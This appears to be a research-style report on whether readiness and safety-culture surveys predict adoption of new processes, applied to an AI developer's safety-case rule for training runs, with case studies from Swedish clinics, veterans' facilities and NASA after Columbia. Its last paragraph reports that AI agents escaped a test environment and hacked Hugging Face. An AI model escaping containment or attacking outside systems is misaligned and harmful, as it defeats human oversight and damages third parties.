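MINISTOP, a Swedish programme to prevent obesity in young children, is one of the cleaner tests. At routine check-ups of children aged two and a half to three, a nurse offers the parents an app and registers the phone numbers of those who accept. The computer system counts the registrations, so nobody has to estimate how often nurses used the programme.

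Fagerström and colleagues invited all 135 nurses at the 48 child health centres that introduced MINISTOP in 2023 to take part. They analysed data from 83 nurses at 37 centres, who had answered the E-Ready questionnaire directly after a start-up meeting. Over the next 19 weeks, these nurses carried out an average of 25 suitable check-ups each, but 34 of them registered no families, and the median was two families.

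None of E-Ready's six dimensions had a statistically significant link with registrations in the final analysis, but two came close. For each additional unit of readiness among colleagues, nurses registered about 1.1 times as many families (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2, p = 0.05). The ratio for workplace conditions, such as time and skills, was also 1.1 (1.0 to 1.3, p = 0.08). If the true ratio were 1.1 across the whole scale, a nurse who scored three units higher on either dimension would register about a third more families.

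The other four dimensions had ratios of 1.0, meaning no detectable relationship. They were the nurse's own experience and skills, support from management, expected consequences for daily work, and attitudes to the change. Attitudes were among the highest-rated dimensions, averaging 7.7 out of 10. Many nurses who welcomed the programme evidently did not use it much.

The two results that narrowly missed significance depend on how the researchers handled starting dates. Centres joined in six waves during the year. Both dimensions were significant before the researchers adjusted for wave (p = 0.02 for workplace conditions and 0.04 for readiness among colleagues), but neither was afterwards. Adjusting is right if the wave mainly reflects the season, because a programme that starts just before the holidays will start slowly. But centres could choose their wave, and Fagerström and colleagues think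 centres probably started when they felt most ready. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The comparison group for the waves also had only five nurses.

However, if none of the six dimensions had any real effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the 5% threshold about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95^6). The analysis also treated nurses at the same centre as unrelated, which can make results look more certain than they are. The positive results are therefore tentative, and another study should check them.

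Management support didn't predict adoption among Swedish child health nurses, but that may not hold at an AI developer. The nurses mostly work alone and decide for themselves whether to offer the app. A training team can't delay a training run if its director has promised the model by a fixed date, so management support should matter more at a developer. The result for colleagues' readiness, meaning whether they discuss the change and share responsibility for it, may carry over better, because a safety case needs an author, a critic and a team that answers the criticism.

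Nineteen weeks may also have been too short. Van Houtven, Drake and colleagues (2023), in *Ready, set, go! The role of organizational readiness to predict adoption*, studied a training programme for family carers of US veterans. According to Fagerström and colleagues' summary, managers' readiness ratings did not predict whether a site adopted the programme within a year, but among the sites that did adopt it, those rated readier started earlier. A readiness score may therefore be better at predicting how soon an organisation adopts a process than whether it does. Speed matters a great deal for the safety-case rule, because the first large run after the starting date could be the dangerous one.

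Fagerström and colleagues also mention a study by Peracca and colleagues in which veterans' facilities with greater readiness were more likely to adopt a dermatology app. A third study, by Livet and colleagues, linked readiness to how acceptable and feasible staff found a new medication programme. But those ratings measure attitudes towards a change, and the example of the Swedish nurses shows that attitudes can differ widely from actual use.

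### Ten labour wards

*Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity in national implementation* reports a more positive result. Ten Swedish labour wards were about to start using a digital guide for recording the progress of a birth. In the four to five weeks between training and launch, 282 staff answered E-Ready. Researchers drew 25 births at random from each ward at 3, 6 and 9 months after launch, 750 in all, and checked how much of the required information staff had entered.

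They concentrated on seven new core items for the wards, about supportive care and decisions shared with the woman. The median share of core items that staff recorded was 85.1% in the three wards with the highest readiness, 83.5% in the middle four and 81.6% in the lowest three (published p < 0.001). The comparison used each ward's total readiness score, so it cannot show which dimensions of readiness mattered.

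That p-value is hard to accept because the test seems to have counted each of the 282 respondents as a separate case. Everyone on a ward shares one fidelity score, so the study has only ten outcomes. In the lowest group, for example, the published quartiles are 76.5% and 81.6%, which are the averages of two of its wards. Using each ward's average for both measures, the correlation between readiness and core fidelity is about 0.48 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.2 to 0.85), with a p-value of about 0.16.

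A correlation of 0.48 would be useful if it were real. In 32 of the 45 pairs of wards, the ward with higher readiness also recorded more of the core items, compared with 22 or 23 expected by chance. But the ward with the second-highest readiness had the third-lowest core fidelity, so a manager who gave extra help only to the least ready wards would have missed it.

Ward size may explain part of the pattern. Wards with more than 2,000 births a year had lower readiness and entered less information, and two of the three least ready wards were that large. Staff on a busy ward have less time to prepare for a new tool and to fill it in. An AI developer should expect the same problem, because its largest training team may have both the lowest readiness score and the tightest schedule. If so, the schedule might predict early starts just as well as the survey.

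The survey was also unlikely to include anyone who avoided the new digital tool altogether, because staff answered the questionnaire inside the tool, although they received an email reminder as well. Of the 1,524 people with access to the tool, 904 had logged in at least once, and 282 of those answered. A developer would make the same mistake if it put its readiness questions on the page where teams upload safety cases.

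Fidelity here means that staff entered the information, whether or not it was accurate. The equivalent for a safety case would be the share of required sections with text in them. Total fidelity across the 24 scored items fell slightly, from 71.9% at three months to 69.4% at nine, while fidelity on the core items stayed at about 83%. If a developer's records followed the same pattern, a check at three months would somewhat overstate how fully staff would later complete the less important sections.

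*School Coordinators' Perceptions of Organizational Readiness Is Associated with Implementation Fidelity* (Bast, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) offers some further support. It surveyed coordinators at 40 Danish schools before a smoking prevention programme began. Schools whose coordinators reported higher readiness carried out the programme more faithfully in the first year. Forty schools are a better basis than ten wards, but all of them had already agreed to take part, so the study does not address whether a school would adopt the programme.

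### The veterans' clinics

Hagedorn and Heideman tested ORCA, the longer readiness questionnaire that also covers evidence and leadership, in US veterans' clinics for substance use disorders. Eleven clinic teams joined a training programme on preventing hepatitis, and nine reported their results. Each team leader filled in ORCA's evidence and context sections six weeks before the training. Afterwards, the leaders reported which of eight recommended practices their clinics had in place.

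Four clinics reported at least six practices, and five reported fewer. The four had significantly higher baseline scores than the five on two subscales. One was about whether the new practices suited patients' needs and preferences, and the other was about leadership culture, including whether leaders reward innovation and ask staff for their opinions. The four also scored higher on five other subscales, but those differences were not significant.

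The survey came before the change, but the study is weak on the other three tests. The same person supplied the readiness score and the outcome. The study covered only nine clinics, one of which lacked the context scores. The outcome counted every practice in place at the end, including any that predated the training. A clinic with a good hepatitis service and a proud leader could have scored high on both measures without changing much. The last report came after one month for one clinic, three months for four and six months for the other four.

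Helfrich and colleagues designed their 2011 protocol to avoid most of these faults. They planned to combine data from four projects, covering 208 respondents at 53 veterans' facilities. They would measure the change in how often staff used a new clinical practice six to nine months after the baseline survey. They would compare facilities rather than individuals, so a facility with ten respondents would count only once.

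The protocol also includes an easy check for the halo effect. In two of the projects, staff would also rate their satisfaction with their leaders and with their pay. Readiness should correlate strongly with satisfaction with leaders, who help make change possible, but much less with satisfaction with pay. If the two correlations are equally strong, the readiness questionnaire is probably measuring general contentment. An AI developer could run the same check by adding one question about pay to its own survey.

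### When commitment falls and effort rises

Readiness scores might also be useful as a running measure, to check whether training and support are working. The best test of this idea is *Readiness to Change Over Time* (Helfrich, Kohn and colleagues, 2018), which analysed a trial in small workplaces around Seattle, such as shops, schools and care providers. The trial randomly assigned 78 workplaces either to receive help with health promotion, such as toolkits and visits from an adviser, or to wait. One person at each workplace, usually the human resources manager, answered questions on readiness at the start and 15 months later, and 72 workplaces completed both surveys.

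The researchers expected the help to raise commitment and confidence, and therefore effort. Effort rose from 1.29 to 2.02 in the workplaces with help and stayed at about 1.2 in the others, on a scale from 1 to 5 covering items such as written goals, a budget and a committee. But change commitment fell in both groups, from 3.65 to 3.37 with help and from 3.69 to 3.30 without it. The questions on change efficacy were too unreliable to interpret, with an alpha of only 0.52 at the start.

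Exhaustion cannot easily explain the fall in commitment, because commitment also fell at workplaces that had not started the programme. The researchers think the likelier cause is regression to the mean. Employers tend to volunteer for a trial when they are unusually enthusiastic, and their enthusiasm later returns to normal. An earlier survey of 201 similar employers supports this, since their average commitment was 3.31, almost the same as in the trial after 15 months. A developer that surveys its staff in the weeks after a serious incident should likewise expect commitment to drop later, even if the safety-case rule is working well.

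*A multi-site study of implementing a school-based health promotion intervention in Sweden* (Annerstedt, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline. It surveyed principals, teachers and school nurses before and after the first year of a health programme. Readiness fell significantly, and so did the staff's views of how acceptable and appropriate the programme was, but not their views of its feasibility. Experience may have made people more realistic, but regression to the mean is just as plausible because the study had no comparison group.

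The Seattle trial shows that practical help can increase effort while commitment is falling. This gives the AI developer a reason to judge the introduction of the rule by the computer logs rather than by whether staff remain enthusiastic about it. The trial did not test whether readiness at the start is useful for forecasting, so it does not rule that out. The effort scores also have a weakness, because workplaces reported their own effort and some received help to set up a committee that counted towards their score.

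The researchers also suggest a different kind of readiness question. Because people predict their own behaviour poorly, it may work better to ask how often similar efforts succeeded in the past and what got in the way. At the developer, the question might be:

*Of the last five review processes that the company introduced, how many did your team still follow a year later?*

Staff can answer a question about past results from memory, and the company can check some of the answers. Asking about those results openly also makes them an advantage instead of a problem.

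### Culture scores and accidents

Researchers have tested culture and climate scores mainly against accidents, injuries and other harm. Following a process is a different outcome from avoiding accidents, so a climate score that predicts injuries may not predict whether staff will adopt a new rule.

The link between safety climate and injuries is well established. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that, among the personal and workplace factors compared, a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries.

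But injuries also influence safety climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated the effect of climate on later injuries from the effect of injuries on later climate. Past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted future injuries. This makes sense, because people who have watched a colleague get hurt have good reason to doubt that management puts safety first. Beus and colleagues also found that, of the topics climate questionnaires cover, perceived management commitment was the most robust predictor of injuries.

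Nuclear power is a closer comparison for AI developers because its main concern is the safety of the plant. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations*, surveyed staff at 63 sites and compared the answers with measures of each site's safety performance. Sites with better culture scores tended to perform better at the time of the survey. The researchers were more cautious about whether the scores predicted later performance.

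Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2011) surveyed staff at eight hospitals before and after the introduction of a surgical checklist (*Changes in Safety Attitude and Relationship to Decreased Postoperative Morbidity and Mortality*). Hospitals where safety attitudes improved more tended to have larger falls in complications. The study compares two changes that happened together, so it does not show whether a good survey score beforehand helped a hospital to use the checklist.

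A larger study did have culture scores from before the programmes began. In *Evaluation of the Association Between Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture (HSOPS) Measures and Catheter-Associated Infections*, Meddings, Reichert and colleagues (2017) followed intensive-care and other units in two US programmes to reduce catheter-associated infections. Infection rates fell, but they had no significant association with the units' scores on the AHRQ culture survey, at the start or over time. This negative result deserves more weight than most of the positive ones because the study covered hundreds of hospitals and took its outcome from infection reports. But infection rates do not measure adoption, and a unit might have followed the new routines closely for reasons the culture survey did not cover.

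Past results can mislead. Ivert and colleagues surveyed seven Swedish labour wards before introducing team meetings. One ward gave the most favourable answers on several subjects, including staffing and communication about errors. It also had the smallest share of newborns in poor condition five minutes after birth, and the lowest rate of severe tears for mothers. However, a good culture may not have caused these medical results. They are from 2023, and most of the survey period came later, so the good results could have led to the favourable answers. The ward also reported by far the best staffing, which could have improved both the answers and the medical results. Another ward, with some of the lowest culture scores, had the same rate of severe tears.

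An AI developer hopes to have no accidents, which is another reason not to validate its survey against them. Within months, it can count how many runs waited for approval. The logs would also contain enough early starts, late approvals and missing dissent reports to compare teams long before the number of catastrophes could be informative.

### How far culture and readiness overlap

Two surveys show that readiness and culture scores overlap a lot on some subjects and hardly at all on others, so the developer cannot always rely on just one of them.

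Quach, Kazis and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational readiness to change as a leverage point for improving safety*, surveyed 1,397 staff at 56 nursing homes for US veterans. They compared each home's average readiness with how its staff rated seven aspects of safety climate. For each additional point of readiness, on a scale from 1 to 5, staff rated senior managers' commitment to safety almost 0.8 standard deviations higher. The difference was 0.75 for supervisors' commitment, 0.62 for how colleagues worked together on safety, and only 0.21 for people's own attitudes. The paper describes readiness as related to all seven aspects, but its table marks only six as significant, the exception being physical hazards in the building.

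A full point is a big difference, because the standard deviation of readiness between homes was only 0.34. Two homes that far apart would differ by about 0.27 standard deviations on senior managers' commitment. Part of this overlap also comes from the questions. The readiness section asks whether senior managers are open to change and support their staff, and the climate section asks whether they are committed to safety. Someone who respects the managers will answer both favourably.

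Ivert and colleagues found the same pattern among 645 labour ward staff. The strongest correlation was −0.79, between the readiness scale on staff shortages and the culture scale on staffing and work pace, which cover nearly the same subject. Trust in the organisation correlated at 0.56 with leaders' support for patient safety but at only 0.21 with the quality of handoffs. Pressure for change from outside the ward was almost unrelated to most aspects of culture.

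Both questionnaires measured general readiness rather than readiness for one specific change, which probably increases the overlap. An item such as "People in my team will hold a large training run until its safety case has approval" should correlate less with climate than an item about whether leaders welcome new ideas. The developer could check this in its pilot. If the specific items correlate with climate at 0.8 or more, they add little.

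Quach and colleagues conclude that readiness "predicted safety climate", but only in the statistical sense that answers about one can be used to estimate answers about the other. Staff answered both sets of questions in the same survey, so the figures would look the same whether readiness improved climate, a good climate made people ready for change, or a capable director produced both. They would also look similar if some staff were in a better mood than others. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show causes. To find out whether readiness comes first, researchers would have to survey the same homes at least twice and check whether readiness in the first survey forecasts how climate changes by the second.

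For the same reason, neither survey can show whether culture or readiness better predicts adoption. That would take a study of many organisations, with both scores from before a change and records of what people did afterwards. Ivert and colleagues have both scores from before a change and will survey the wards again. But with seven wards, a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 to be significant, so they could miss even a fairly strong relationship.

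Until a stronger study appears, readiness scores are a better choice than culture scores for forecasting adoption, because researchers have at least tested whether they predict it. The relationship is probably modest, and questions about colleagues and working conditions look more promising than questions about attitudes. Culture scores can still identify weak points, such as a fear of speaking up. Neither kind of score is accurate enough to decide which teams can be trusted to follow a new process without checks.

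In the table, confidence refers to how well each result supports using the measure to forecast adoption or fidelity.

| Measure before the change | Outcome | Design | Effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Ready: colleagues' readiness and workplace conditions | Families registered in 19 weeks | 83 nurses in 37 centres; computer records (Fagerström and colleagues) | About 1.1 times as many per unit (p = 0.05 and 0.08) | Low |
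| E-Ready: the other four dimensions, including management support and attitudes | Families registered in 19 weeks | The same study | None detected | Low, and perhaps different where managers control the work |
| E-Ready: total score | Core items recorded over nine months | Ten labour wards; sampled records | Correlation of about 0.48 between ward averages (p ≈ 0.16) | Low |
| Managers' readiness ratings | Adoption of a carers' programme within a year | Veterans' sites (Van Houtven and colleagues) | None for adoption; earlier start among adopters | Low |
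| School coordinators' readiness ratings | Fidelity in the first year | 40 schools that had agreed to take part (Bast and colleagues) | Positive | Low to moderate |
| ORCA: leadership culture and fit with patients' needs | Hepatitis practices in place after one to six months | Nine clinics; leaders' own reports (Hagedorn and Heideman) | Higher scores in clinics with more practices | Very low |
| Safety climate | Injuries, not adoption | Meta-analyses | Clear link, but stronger from past injuries to climate | High for a link with injuries; none for adoption |
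| AHRQ culture survey | Catheter infections, not adoption | Units in hundreds of hospitals | None detected | Moderate for infections; none for adoption |

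## From the result to a plan for the change

Managers can't tell from a survey result what to do next. If a training team scores low on readiness, the AI developer could explain the safety-case rule again, hire reviewers, rewrite the rule or put it off, and some of these would be wasted effort. Models of organisational change include advice on this choice. Managers use these models widely, but researchers have seldom tested any of them as a whole.

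### Four models of change

The psychologist Kurt Lewin wrote in 1947 that to make a lasting change, a group must unfreeze its present habits, move to new ones and freeze those in place. He saw habits as a balance between forces that push for a change and forces that hold it back, so a planner starts by listing both. At the developer, fear of an incident and the leaders' vetoes push teams to wait for approval, while release dates and fixed bookings for computing time push them to start without it. Lewin preferred weakening the forces against a change to adding pressure for it, because added pressure also raises tension. By that reasoning, making the bookings movable would help more than sending reminders.

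Lewin had experimental evidence for involving people in the decision. During the Second World War, his team tried to persuade American housewives to serve unfamiliar organ meats. Of those who heard a lecture, 3% later served one, compared with 32% of those who discussed the problem in a group and decided together. The groups were small, the women reported their own behaviour, and the experiment did not test the three stages. Cummings, Bridgman and Brown, in *Unfreezing change as three steps* (2016), argue that later writers built the famous three-stage model from very little in Lewin's own work.

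John Kotter of Harvard Business School published his eight steps in 1995, after watching more than 100 companies try to change. Leaders create urgency, gather a powerful coalition, form a vision, communicate it, remove obstacles, produce early wins, build on them, and anchor the change in the culture. The planner first has to find out whether enough managers, about 75% by Kotter's estimate, think business as usual is unacceptable. A 2012 review by Appelbaum and colleagues found support for most of the steps individually but no study of all eight together. Urgency is also an awkward tool for an AI developer, because urgency about rivals is one reason a team might start its run early.

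ADKAR, a change model from Jeff Hiatt of the consultancy Prosci, applies to individuals. The letters stand for awareness of the need to change, desire to take part, knowledge of how, ability to do it, and reinforcement afterwards. The planner rates each person on all five and works on the earliest one with a low rating. For example, a researcher who knows why the company wants safety cases but sees no value in them lacks desire, so a course on writing them would not help. Most of the evidence for ADKAR comes from surveys by Prosci, which sells training in the model.

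The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR), which health researchers published in 2009 and updated in 2022, is a list of conditions that may help or hinder a new practice, with no fixed sequence of steps. The conditions fall into five domains: the practice, the organisation, the world outside the organisation, the people involved, and the process of introducing the practice. In a 2013 study of five veterans' facilities introducing a weight-management programme, Damschroder and Lowery found that 10 of 31 CFIR conditions clearly separated the more successful facilities from the less successful. That is more direct evidence than the other three models have, but it comes from only five sites. Identifying an obstacle also doesn't show how to remove it. When Waltz and colleagues asked experts in 2019 to match remedies to CFIR obstacles, the experts often disagreed.

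The developer could reasonably use CFIR as a checklist for interviews and take ideas from the other three. It has no good reason to follow any of the sequences strictly.

### Matching the response to the scores

Commitment and efficacy, the two halves of readiness, call for different responses. The table applies them to the safety-case rule.

| | High efficacy | Low efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| High commitment | Proceed: apply the rule to the team's next large run and check the start time in the logs | Add resources and training: provide reviewers, writing time and a worked example from a past run |
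| Low commitment | Reopen the case for the change: hear the team's objections and be willing to alter the rule | Postpone or redesign: simplify the process, and hold back the riskiest runs or use a simpler safeguard meanwhile |

The table follows from Weiner's theory, but nobody has tested it as a decision rule. The developer would have to decide in advance what counts as high, and could reuse the standard of 80% agreement that a run would wait. It would then place each team in the table separately.

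Suppose nine of a team's ten members say they would wait, but only four think they could answer a dissent report in time. Management then has to find out what kind of help the team needs. If each review takes two reviewers ten working days, three reviewers with 20 working days a month can complete three reviews a month. A company that plans five large runs a month would fall behind by two every month, and training the teams to write better would not help. It needs more reviewers, fewer runs or shorter reviews.

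A capable team that sees no point in safety cases is harder to deal with. Vetoes and performance reviews may get the team to write the documents, but it may comply only on paper. The team's objection may also be right. If the engineers say their time would be better spent on adversarial testing, management could shorten the template and make test results the main evidence. Reopening the discussion will achieve little if staff can see that management has already decided.

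When both scores are low, postponing the rule while the runs go ahead leaves the developer with the risk it was worried about. If the danger is serious, the developer should delay the runs as well, or use a safeguard that needs little skill or enthusiasm, such as having a second person release the computing time.

### Trials of fitting the help to the obstacles

The table is based on the assumption that help works better when it fits the obstacles an assessor has found. Health researchers call this tailoring. A Cochrane review by Baker and colleagues, *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (2015), covered 32 studies of health professionals. Across the 15 studies with data that could be combined, tailoring raised the odds that professionals followed the recommended practice by a factor of 1.56 (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 1.93).

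An odds ratio of 1.56 is easier to judge as a percentage. If half of the developer's runs would wait for approval without tailored help, the odds of waiting are 1 to 1. Tailored help would raise them to 1.56 to 1, which means 61% of runs would wait, with a range of 56% to 66%. For a developer starting at 20%, the same odds ratio would raise the share to 28%. Baker and colleagues described the effect as variable and small to moderate.

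The estimate also mixes two kinds of comparison. Some studies compared tailored help with help that did not address known obstacles. Others compared it with no help at all, so they cannot show whether the tailoring mattered. The Seattle workplace trial, in which effort rose while commitment fell, cannot show this either. Helfrich and colleagues report that each workplace with help received recommendations tailored to its current practices, while the comparison group got no help during the trial. One group also got support to set up a wellness committee, but its results differed little from those of the group with the standard help. A better test of tailoring would give every workplace the same hours of help and fit the content to local obstacles in only half of them.

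Later results have been less encouraging. A European project called Tailored Implementation for Chronic Diseases ran trials in five countries, and most of its programmes had little or no effect on their main outcomes. The assessors may have picked the wrong obstacles, or chosen weak remedies for the right ones.

This evidence justifies a short search for obstacles but not an elaborate one. The developer should also check within the first few runs whether the remedy is working, because remedies that seem to suit the obstacle often fail.

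### NASA after Columbia

NASA tried a baseline survey, an intervention and a repeat survey after losing the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven on their return to Earth on 1 February 2003. The investigation board found that NASA's history and culture had contributed as much to the accident as any technical failure. NASA set out to make measurable progress within six months and broad changes within three years. It hired a consulting firm, Behavioral Science Technology (BST), which had 30 days to assess the culture and write a plan.

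For its *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004), BST invited staff at 11 sites to answer an anonymous online survey and also held interviews. It left out contractors. The response rate was 45.2% among federal employees but only 14.4% at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The survey defined "mission safety" as avoiding injury or damage to a mission or its hardware, so that people would not answer about workplace hazards such as slippery floors.

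BST compared NASA's results with those of 222 other organisations. NASA was above the 90th percentile for relations within work groups, incident reporting, and speaking up to co-workers about safety. It scored lowest on caring about its staff (46th percentile) and on upward communication about safety (62nd). People worked well with their colleagues but were less comfortable taking a safety concern to management.

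These rankings depended heavily on the comparison with other organisations. Staff rated upward communication at about 3.8 out of 5 and the credibility of management at 3.33, yet credibility reached the 77th percentile because most other organisations scored lower on it. An AI developer with the same raw scores and no comparison group would probably have picked credibility as the bigger problem.

The baseline also contained two other warning signs. Executives rated the organisation's support for its staff at 3.82, while employees without a leadership role rated it at 3.07. The 2.6% of respondents who did not name their unit gave answers averaging 0.25 points lower, and 0.41 lower on management credibility. BST called this a red flag, because other people with the same fears may not have answered.

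After NASA staff said in a survey that they were afraid to speak up, one senior official warned, "If we can't change the people, we'll change out the people," according to Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004). Such a threat may change managers' behaviour, but it is a strange response to staff who are afraid to speak up.

BST's plan concentrated on leaders, on the theory that their behaviour drives the culture. From mid-April 2004, it worked at Glenn Research Center, Stennis Space Center and two directorates of Johnson Space Center. ISHN's *NASA's safety culture* (2005), a series in an industrial safety magazine, describes what managers there received:

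- individual coaching, based on ratings and interviews from the people above, below and beside them
- regular feedback from observers, who recorded when a manager used a desired behaviour and when he or she missed an opportunity
- two days of training in cognitive bias, giving feedback, building trust and valuing minority opinions

In September, BST repeated the survey with the same questions. ISHN reports that scores on every scale had improved at all three centres, and that managers' scores had risen more than other staff's. BST's president said in a press release on SpaceNews, *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey*, that the process was working faster than many organisations had managed.

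That claim goes beyond the evidence. BST designed the programme, delivered it and measured the result. Its account in ISHN does not compare these centres with ones that had not yet started, so scores may have risen everywhere as the agency prepared to fly again. Regression to the mean could explain the gains at Glenn and Stennis, which started with low scores, but not those at Johnson, which started high. More people answered the second survey at most locations, so the mix of respondents may have changed too. Managers had also spent five months learning which behaviours BST wanted to see.

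Outsiders and former insiders were less impressed. In December 2004, the astronaut John Young said he had asked about 100 people in the astronaut office whether NASA had changed its culture, and nobody raised a hand. ISHN's *Perceptions clash on NASA's safety culture* (2004) also reports that BST itself had warned that the reforms had not reached six other facilities or the contractors. James Wetherbee, another astronaut, resigned from the safety staff at Johnson and said the agency was operating the same way as before (ISHN's *Revolution in the air*). A show of hands and a resignation are weak evidence about a whole agency, but both men knew NASA well.

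BST's plan covered three years, and the firm had warned NASA against treating culture as a project with a start and an end. According to Cowing (2005), who edits the blog NASA Watch, NASA was terminating BST's contract at the end of June 2005, about 15 months after the plan.

The most detailed judgement came that August from the group that oversaw the shuttle's return to flight. Its final report found significant progress, but seven of the group's 26 members wrote a separate critique, as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go* reports. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) describes a review in February 2005 at which a senior manager said that items did not need certification to fly, and nobody present contradicted the manager. To avoid more waivers, the shuttle's external tank team listed the gaps in certification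 in a "Verification Limitations Document". The seven also concluded that "more people were talking, but not many more were listening."

In BST's baseline, the shuttle programme had the highest score of 18 programmes for upward communication (3.95) and shared the highest for safety climate (4.09). BST thought the attention after the accident might explain these scores. But employees can feel free to raise a concern that their managers then ignore, so the AI developer should record what happens to dissent as well as asking whether people feel able to express it. If 20 dissent reports in a row change nothing, a high score for openness is weak evidence of a good safety culture.

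The seven members were a minority, wrote with hindsight and judged the return to flight rather than BST's programme. But other evidence suggests that managers benefited more than their staff. *Work Remains for NASA's Culture Change* reports from a NASA risk conference that communication had improved among managers, but that a space station employee said the improvement didn't necessarily reach her level.

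NASA kept surveying its culture. A presentation by Dillinger lists BST's work among several reviews, including a 2007 survey. NASA's *Speaking Up Makes a Difference* (2018) mentions quarterly check-ins between supervisors and staff and more safety meetings. Yet in February 2026, the agency's administrator blamed decision-making and leadership for the most troubling failures in the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. That was more than 20 years after BST's work, too late to show whether the work succeeded. Finding out whether the 2004 gains lasted would have required asking the same centres the same questions for several years, alongside centres that had not taken part.

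### Can anyone install a culture?

Some researchers would say that NASA's mistake was to treat culture as something a consultant can put in place. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) borrow Susan Silbey's comparison that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. It affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but it does not ensure that anyone takes them. A junior employee can overrule a senior one only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

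The safety-case rule assigns a colleague to write a dissent report, but assigning a critic may not be enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not sincere or the others saw it as a procedure. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Without these, people could start skipping the dissent report when they read the safety case.

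The objection is persuasive against installing a culture but much less so against measuring one, because a survey can find obstacles without anyone believing that a higher score is the goal. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a nuclear power plant department that used a culture survey as a key part of examining itself and learning. The questions have to be specific enough for this, however. Parke and Dismukes (2008) complain that most aerospace surveys neither cover the areas that contributed to past accidents nor identify problems precisely enough to fix.

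Kroll and colleagues also describe a practice that planners can introduce. At many large technology companies, site reliability engineers get leaders to agree in advance how much service failure is tolerable. Once failures exceed that amount, delaying a launch becomes acceptable despite the cost. Leaders can usually override the limit, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. The AI developer could copy this by deciding before a run which flaws in a safety case will stop it, and by requiring leaders to explain every exception to all staff. This would change what happens when safety conflicts with the schedule, whatever people's attitudes are. However, reliable service also makes money, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, and a safety delay may not.

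### Rules first or assessment first?

Someone worried about the next training run could object that surveys waste time. Training runs continue while the developer pilots its questionnaire, and a rule may change behaviour long before attitudes do. One example is the NUMMI car factory in California, which General Motors closed in 1982. It reopened in 1984 as a joint venture with Toyota, with largely the same workforce. Workers could now pull a cord to get help and stop the line. John Shook, who worked on the venture for Toyota, recalls in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that absenteeism fell from 20% or more to about 2%. He argues that people changed what they did before they changed how they thought.

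The example supports acting early, but Toyota did more than announce a rule. It trained hundreds of workers and supervisors in Japan, and supervisors came to help when someone pulled the cord. In the table's terms, Toyota raised efficacy as it introduced the new demand.

NASA's return to flight shows the risk of planning changes in haste. Crippen and colleagues say that the agency committed to the investigation board's recommendations before assessing what they would involve, and repeatedly set launch dates only months away. Engineers told Crippen's group that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known the shuttles would be grounded for two years. This example concerns engineering more than culture, but a company that writes its safety-case template in a weekend could regret it for the same reason.

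How long the developer can spend on assessment before adopting a rule depends on what the rule requires of people. A lock that withholds computing time until a senior leader approves works even if the team resents it, so the developer can introduce it at once. An assessment is more useful before a rule that requires an honest argument about a model's dangers, because making one takes skill and goodwill. The assessment need not take long, since BST assessed a whole space agency in 30 days, and the lock can protect the company in the meantime.

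A sensible middle course is a small trial in which the developer applies the full process to a few runs before extending it to all of them, with the lock in place everywhere. The trial should include at least one reluctant team, because volunteers would make the process look easier than it is. NASA was right to choose both low-scoring and high-scoring centres, but it would have learned more by drawing lots to decide which centres started first and surveying the others at the same time. The developer can do both with its training teams.

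Before the trial, each team could hold what Kroll and colleagues call a premortem, in which members imagine that the process has failed and list the reasons. The exercise makes it easier to voice doubts. The developer should also write down which results would make it change the process, such as a review that takes more than ten working days or a dissent report that gets no substantive answer.

A few good runs would not prove that the process works. If teams tried to start early in 20% of runs, there would still be about a 50% chance of seeing no attempts in three runs (0.8³ = 0.51). So the developer should keep the lock after a successful trial and continue to count attempted early starts as it extends the process to more teams.

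## What outsiders can tell about culture at AI developers

The AI developer can count attempted early starts in its own logs. Regulators, investors and job applicants cannot see those logs and can rarely survey the staff, so they have to judge the company's culture from its written policies, published ratings, former employees' accounts and sometimes a lawsuit.

### Ratings of companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on a scale from A+ to F. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts assigns grades based on that evidence.

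Culture falls mainly under the governance and accountability domain, which has four indicators: the company's structure and mandate, the openness of its whistleblowing policy, the quality of that policy, and its reporting culture and record with whistleblowers. In July 2026, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are mostly about speaking up, and none of the indicators covers production pressure or whether staff believe a release would wait for a safety check.

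The evidence comes from public documents and a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. But companies, rather than their employees, answer the questions. A company can truthfully report that it has an anonymous channel for concerns even if its engineers are afraid to use it. If a company did not answer, an F grade may reflect either bad practice or a lack of evidence.

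The reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute publishes only their average grade, so readers can't check how far the panel agreed.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C for governance does not reflect later events. In July, for example, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

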